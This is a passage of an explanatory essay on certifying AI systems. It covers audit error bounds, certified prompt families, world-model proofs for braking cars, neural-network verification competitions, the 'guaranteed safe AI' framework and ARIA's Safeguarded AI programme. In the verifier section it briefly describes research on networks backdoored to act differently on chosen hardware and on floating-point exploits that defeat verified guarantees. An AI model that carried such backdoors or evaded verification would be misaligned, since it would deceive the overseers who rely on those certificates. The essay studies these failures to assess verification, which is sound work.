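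If an audit finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of claims checked, so a bound of 0.1% requires checking about 3,000 claims. Finding one error among 300 checked claims raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

The 95% refers to the audit procedure. A batch with more than 1% false claims has less than a 5% chance of passing a single such audit. But if a developer repeats the audit with fresh samples until one contains no false claims, a batch with 1% false claims has about an even chance of passing within 14 attempts.

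An audit of a fixed batch doesn't require the claims to be exchangeable, because the auditor picks the sample at random. The bound holds even if an adversary wrote the claims, as long as the batch was complete before the auditor chose the sample. The bound doesn't cover claims the system makes later unless they resemble those in the batch.

The auditor also has to recognise errors. If the auditor misses one false claim in five, the bound rises from 1% to about 1.2%, and it rises much further if the auditor is an AI system that makes the same mistakes as the one it audits. The auditor must also sample claims individually from the whole batch. Checking all 50 claims in each of six reports still makes 300 checks, but errors often cluster within reports, so those six may reveal little about the rest.

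### Certifying a family of prompts

*Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2024) uses the same kind of statistics to test a model on a precisely defined family of prompts. The prompts are built from a database of linked facts, for example about drugs and diseases. One family asks which drug treats disease B but is unsafe for people with disease A. A program randomly picks the diseases, which of their names to use, and how to word the question. It then adds the passages needed to answer the question, sometimes shuffled and mixed with distracting ones.

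The family contains too many prompts to test them all, so the researchers draw a random sample and calculate an interval for the model's success rate. If a model answered 200 of 250 prompts correctly, the 95% interval would run from roughly 75% to 85%. The method needs only the model's replies, so it works for commercial models whose weights are secret. Distracting and jumbled passages consistently made the models less accurate.

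Chaudhary and colleagues correctly describe these intervals as formal guarantees, but the guarantees cover only prompts that the program might generate. They don't extend to questions a doctor writes. They are more useful when software writes the prompts, as when a hospital system fills in the same template for every patient. The family of prompts can then closely match actual use, provided the program picks drugs and diseases as often as they occur among the patients.

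### From single claims to whole reports

A low error rate per claim can still mean a high error rate per report. If a report makes 50 claims, and each is independently 98% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is

0.98^50 ≈ 0.36

So almost two thirds of such reports contain at least one false claim. For 90% of them to be entirely true, each claim would have to be about 99.8% reliable. To establish this reliability with 95% confidence, an auditor would need to check about 1,420 claims, nearly five times as many as for the 1% bound, and find none false.

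Errors in real reports aren't independent, because a model that misreads a source may repeat the mistake throughout. If 2% of claims are false and each report has 50 claims, reports contain one false claim on average. That could mean that every report has exactly one false claim and none is entirely true, or that 2% of reports are entirely false and the other 98% are entirely true. The error rate per claim is the same in both cases, so someone who needs a guarantee about reports has to audit whole reports.

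Mohri and Hashimoto's guarantee applies to whole answers, but the chance of a false claim still grows when someone combines several answers. If ten answers are each 90% likely to be free of false claims and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are is about 35%.

A bound on the error rate over all claims may also not hold for a subset selected from them. Suppose a company has a model propose 1,000 drug candidates, each with a supporting claim, and pursues the ten that sound most promising. A claim can sound promising because it is false, so the error rate among the ten may be far higher than among the 1,000. The company should check those ten individually, which takes little work.

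### When a bound can replace checking

If each error does a separate, limited amount of harm, the choice between checking every claim and relying on the bound depends on cost. Suppose checking a claim costs $5 and at most 1% of claims are false. If a false claim does $100 of damage, skipping the check costs at most $1 per claim on average, so relying on the bound makes sense. If a false claim does $100,000 of damage, skipping the check could cost up to $1,000 per claim on average, so someone should check each one.

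A bound on the error rate is therefore good enough for tagging photographs, estimating how many customer complaints concern late deliveries, or choosing which documents a person should read first. Cherian and colleagues suggest that some errors are acceptable in holiday recommendations or in a list of approved drugs that might also treat COVID. A wrong entry on that list would waste some research effort, but trials would follow before any patient took the drug for COVID outside a study.

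A bound on the error rate is not enough when a single error can ruin the result and nobody would catch it in time. If 99 of 100 patients receive the right dose, the other patient may still be harmed. One false lemma can invalidate a long proof, and an attacker will look for the one input that exposes a security hole in software. Even a low error rate can affect many people. At 0.1%, a million decisions about welfare benefits include 1,000 wrong ones, and the office can't find them without checking individual cases or giving people a way to appeal.

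## Certifying claims about the physical world and future behaviour

A proof that a car won't hit an obstacle has to be about a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the car and its surroundings behave, rather than the physical road, brakes and weather.

Suppose that in the world model, a car drives at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), reacts within half a second, and slows by 8 metres per second for every second of braking. It travels 10 metres before it starts to brake and 20² ÷ (2 × 8) = 25 metres while braking. If the controller brakes when a stationary obstacle is 40 metres away, the car will therefore never hit it, and a short Lean proof could certify this. On a wet road that halves the braking power, the car needs 60 metres to stop and hits the obstacle at about 45 km/h, even though the proof is still valid, because the proof's premise about braking is false there.

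A more cautious world model could allow for any braking power between 3 and 8. The controller would then have to start braking 77 metres from an obstacle, which is far enough on the wet road but not on ice, and its sensors would have to detect obstacles at that distance. Only measurements can show that a world model matches the world, which here means that the brakes and sensors are good enough. Those measurements come from past trips, while the claim is about future ones.

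### Fetzer's argument about programs

The philosopher James Fetzer made a similar argument about all software in a 1988 article, reprinted as *Program Verification* (Fetzer, 2001). Mathematicians can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is an abstract object. But a running program is a physical process, and whether the machine follows the algorithm depends on its circuits and power supply. No proof can establish that it will, although observation can support the claim.

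Many computer scientists reacted angrily. *Editorial Process Verification*, a joint letter to the journal that had published the article, called it "not a serious scientific analysis" and objected that program verification had never aimed to give an absolute guarantee. In *Fetzer*, a mailing-list post, Ladkin (2019) offers a short refutation. A one-step proof shows that any real, running program meets a specification that is true of everything, so verification can't be impossible. This refutes the literal claim, but meeting a specification that excludes nothing doesn't show whether a car will stop.

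Fetzer and his critics disagreed less than their tone suggests. In a later online discussion, Fetzer insisted that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics. He denied only that it could guarantee what a machine will do, or that it should be the main way to assess software. His critics didn't claim an absolute guarantee either.

How much the gap matters depends on the evidence for the premises. Processors almost always do arithmetic correctly, and people can repeat a calculation on other machines, as dozens did with Alpöge's Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Fetzer's argument applies to that proof too, but gives little reason to doubt the proof. Nobody has comparable evidence about what pedestrians will do.

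### Proving that small changes don't alter a label

A self-driving car may use a neural network to recognise obstacles. The property that researchers most often try to certify for such networks is *local robustness*, which Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, state formally. Take an image x\*, the label y that the network gives it, and a permitted amount of change ε. The network is robust at x\* if, for every image x and every label i,

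‖x − x\*‖ ≤ ε implies score of y for x ≥ score of i for x

The size of a change, ‖x − x\*‖, is often measured as the largest change in any single colour value. These values usually run from 0 to 255, so ε = 1/255 lets each value rise or fall by one step. Even a 32 × 32 pixel image then has more than 10^1465 variants, far too many to test.

Verifiers calculate with ranges instead. Suppose x measures a change in brightness between −1 and 1, and the score for "stop sign" exceeds the next-highest score by

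max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x) + 0.5

The first term is between 0 and 2 and the second is between 0 and 1, so the lead is at least 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5. Because this bound is negative, it doesn't prove that "stop sign" always wins, so the verifier splits the range of x in two. If x is between −1 and 0, the second term is 0, so the lead is at least 0.5. If x is between 0 and 1, the first term is at least 1 and the second is at most 1, so the lead is at least 0.5. These two cases prove that "stop sign" wins for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

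Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools in the field's annual competition refine this method and run it on graphics processors. The largest network in the competition was VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties set for this network, covering changes that ranged from a single pixel to every pixel. The language model whose replies Sable proves is more than 200 times larger than VGGNet-16.

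Networks can be hard to verify even when they are small. α,β-CROWN found a proof or a counterexample for only 38 of 60 deliberately difficult questions about smaller image classifiers. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are also hard to verify. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties for two transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each.

### Faults in the verifiers

A tool called ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proving all 200 of those transformer properties. It may be unusually good at transformers, or some of its proofs may be wrong. The competition results can't show which, because the test's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples.

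If a tool finds an altered image that changes the label, the organisers can easily check this counterexample by running the network on it. But tools don't have to supply a proof when they report that no such image exists, so users have to trust a complicated program. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs as a long-term goal.

Some verifiers give wrong answers. SobolBox draws its conclusions from samples, and its developer describes its positive results as "high-confidence but unsound". One test in the main competition contains counterexamples that standard searches miss, to catch tools that wrongly report a proof. On its 60 questions, the organisers counted eight incorrect results from NeuralSAT and one from α,β-CROWN, though these counts can include invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. α,β-CROWN had no other incorrect results in the main competition, where it settled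 3,164 questions. Vibecheck, which researchers created with Claude in two months, came second with no incorrect results, but nobody has proved that it is sound.

Even a verifier without such faults may prove something about a network that differs from the one that actually runs. Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but real computers round, so the order of operations can change the result. In the common double-precision format, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0, but 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) uses rounding errors to construct images that violate the guarantees of verified networks.

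Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of a computer's arithmetic and behave differently on a chosen type of machine. None of the verifiers they tested accounted for this. Verifying the network in exact arithmetic wouldn't help unless the deployed network also used it. An attacker has to plant such a backdoor, so the result doesn't mean that ordinary certified networks often fail, but it is an example of the gap Fetzer described between a mathematical object and a running program. Whole-number arithmetic with bounded rounding errors is a possible remedy.

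### A robust label can still be wrong

The competition report includes results for networks trained to be both accurate and easy to certify. CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in ten categories, and TinyImageNet has 200.

| Test images and permitted change | Labelled correctly | Labelled correctly and proved robust |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
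| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

The researchers could calculate these percentages because people had already labelled the test images. For a new photograph, a verifier can prove that small changes don't alter the network's label, but it can't check that label against what the photograph shows. A network that labels every picture "cat" is robust at every image for any ε, but it labels only one in ten CIFAR-10 images correctly.

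Only a network that gives every image the same label can be robust everywhere. A long series of tiny changes can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a truck. If none of those changes altered the label, the truck would still be labelled "cat". A useful network must therefore change the label somewhere along the way, so each new image needs its own robustness certificate, and images close to a change of label can't have one.

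The certificate also covers only the changes it specifies. In one of the competition's tests, on an indoor robot's camera, three tools settled 99 of the 100 questions. But the camera in these questions moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Such a proof doesn't cover fog, a sticker on a sign or a view from across the street.

Other properties are closer to what a controller has to do. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Three tools settled all 186 questions about which advice the networks give in which situations, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. A proof that the aircraft won't collide would also need a world model of how aircraft fly and how pilots respond.

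Another test, which does include a world model, is to determine whether a neural network can keep a quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) stable. Two tools proved 68 of the 80 properties and found counterexamples to the other 12. However, the drone in these proofs moves in only two dimensions, and a second neural network, trained to approximate the equations of motion, computes its movement. Someone would still have to compare that approximation with a real drone.

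### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes certifying whole AI systems with three components. The world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, the safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and the verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee can be a proof that the system never violates the specification or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

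They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives examples from each scale.

| Component | Low grade | Middle grade | High grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | A learned simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | A model proved to agree with the laws of physics |
| Safety specification (0–7) | Human judges' intuitions | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Everything that people might want, in every context |
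| Verifier (0–10) | Improvised tests | An automated search that would cover every input if it ran forever | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure |

A verifier must reach at least grade 8, which requires knowing how much of the possible behaviour remains unchecked. But a high grade for one component doesn't make up for a low grade for another. The braking proof's verifier would get a 9, yet the car crashed because the world model was wrong about the road.

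Dalrymple and colleagues consider tests alone too weak for dangerous systems. They write that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a failure probably has a failure rate below one per million miles. But a car with exactly that rate would have a 37% chance of passing this test, so the evidence is weak. The test gives 95% confidence only that the rate is below about three failures per million miles. This limit also assumes that conditions stay the same, but other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to self-driving cars.

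### Objections and replies

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If it has at most a probability ε of being wrong in each step, a system that is proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

If ε is one in a million per second, this is about 92% for a day but practically zero for a year. The system may do much better, since not every error in the model leads to harm, but the certificate doesn't show that it will. The value of ε is also a premise, and data from familiar conditions may be weak evidence about new ones.

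Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system capable of threatening humanity would have to predict the world well enough to carry out complicated plans, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because a system can do great harm by mistake, without predicting anything accurately, and its ability to predict people wouldn't give auditors a model they could inspect. They themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both understandable and highly accurate.

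Their alternative is to allow for every behaviour in a broad set instead of predicting what a person will do. For example, a world model could let a pedestrian run in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. Someone standing 2 metres from a car's lane could then enter it in two thirds of a second. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² would have to pass at no more than 12 km/h to be certain of stopping before then, even if it reacted instantly. The guarantee doesn't depend on any theory of human behaviour, but few people would accept a car that slows down this much for everyone on the pavement.

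Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't show whether a molecule is poisonous, because this also depends on facts about human cells that physics alone doesn't determine. They suggest inferring these facts from data and allowing cautiously for uncertainty. One of their examples, an AI system for medical diagnosis, would need a world model that describes the human body in all its complexity. Nobody has such a model yet, so a certificate for a treatment can show only that the recommendation follows from studies and stated assumptions.

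A specification can also miss the harm people care about. "Never give harmful advice" has no agreed formal definition, and a capable system may satisfy a measurable substitute in ways its designers didn't foresee. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety have this difficulty, and that narrower tasks avoid much of it. Engineers could build a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. That would be valuable, but the proof wouldn't show that the list of pathogens is complete.

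For self-driving cars, they propose that monitors check during every trip whether the world model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system takes over, with a simpler specification and weaker assumptions. In the braking example, a monitor might detect that the road allows a braking power of only 1.5, half the assumed minimum of 3. If the car slows to 36 km/h in time, it needs 38 metres to stop, well within the 77 metres at which it starts to brake.

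This is the most practical of the replies, because it limits how long the car relies on a false premise. But the monitor has to detect the problem before the car needs to brake, and a patch of ice may give no warning. The monitor can also detect only changes its sensors measure. A car can usually slow down, but some systems have no safe backup action. An aircraft, for example, can't stop in mid-air.

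### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is a £59 million programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Dalrymple launched it, and Nora Ammann now directs it. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's updated plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that the original aim was to show that frontier AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. The programme was also meant to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks those guarantees.

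The programme has since changed direction. It had set aside £18 million to develop specialised AI systems, but in November 2025 ARIA said it expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive soon without its help (ARIA, 2025). It moved the money to tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs. ARIA also cancelled a planned funding call for applications that combine software with physical processes, and made cybersecurity its first priority. Ammann writes that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

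These decisions don't show that guarantees about the physical world are impossible. The first projects on physical applications are continuing, and ARIA still plans to extend the work to areas such as energy and transport. But the programme is due to end in late 2027, and its most immediate goals now concern software and hardware, where world models are much easier to write. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade systems, including code on millions of Android devices.

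One of the physical projects concerns the supply of medicines. The web page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme describes interviews with more than 80 professionals, mathematical models of supply chains, and work with industrial partners to build and test AI systems. It gives no measurements of how a certified system performed.

Ammann cites HACMS, an earlier programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, as an example of what is possible. Its researchers put formally verified software, including the operating-system kernel seL4, into real machines such as a helicopter that can carry a crew. The verified components withstood sustained attacks by security testers. This is good evidence that proofs about software can hold up on real hardware, but it concerns whether attackers can break into the software, and a helicopter can crash for many other reasons.
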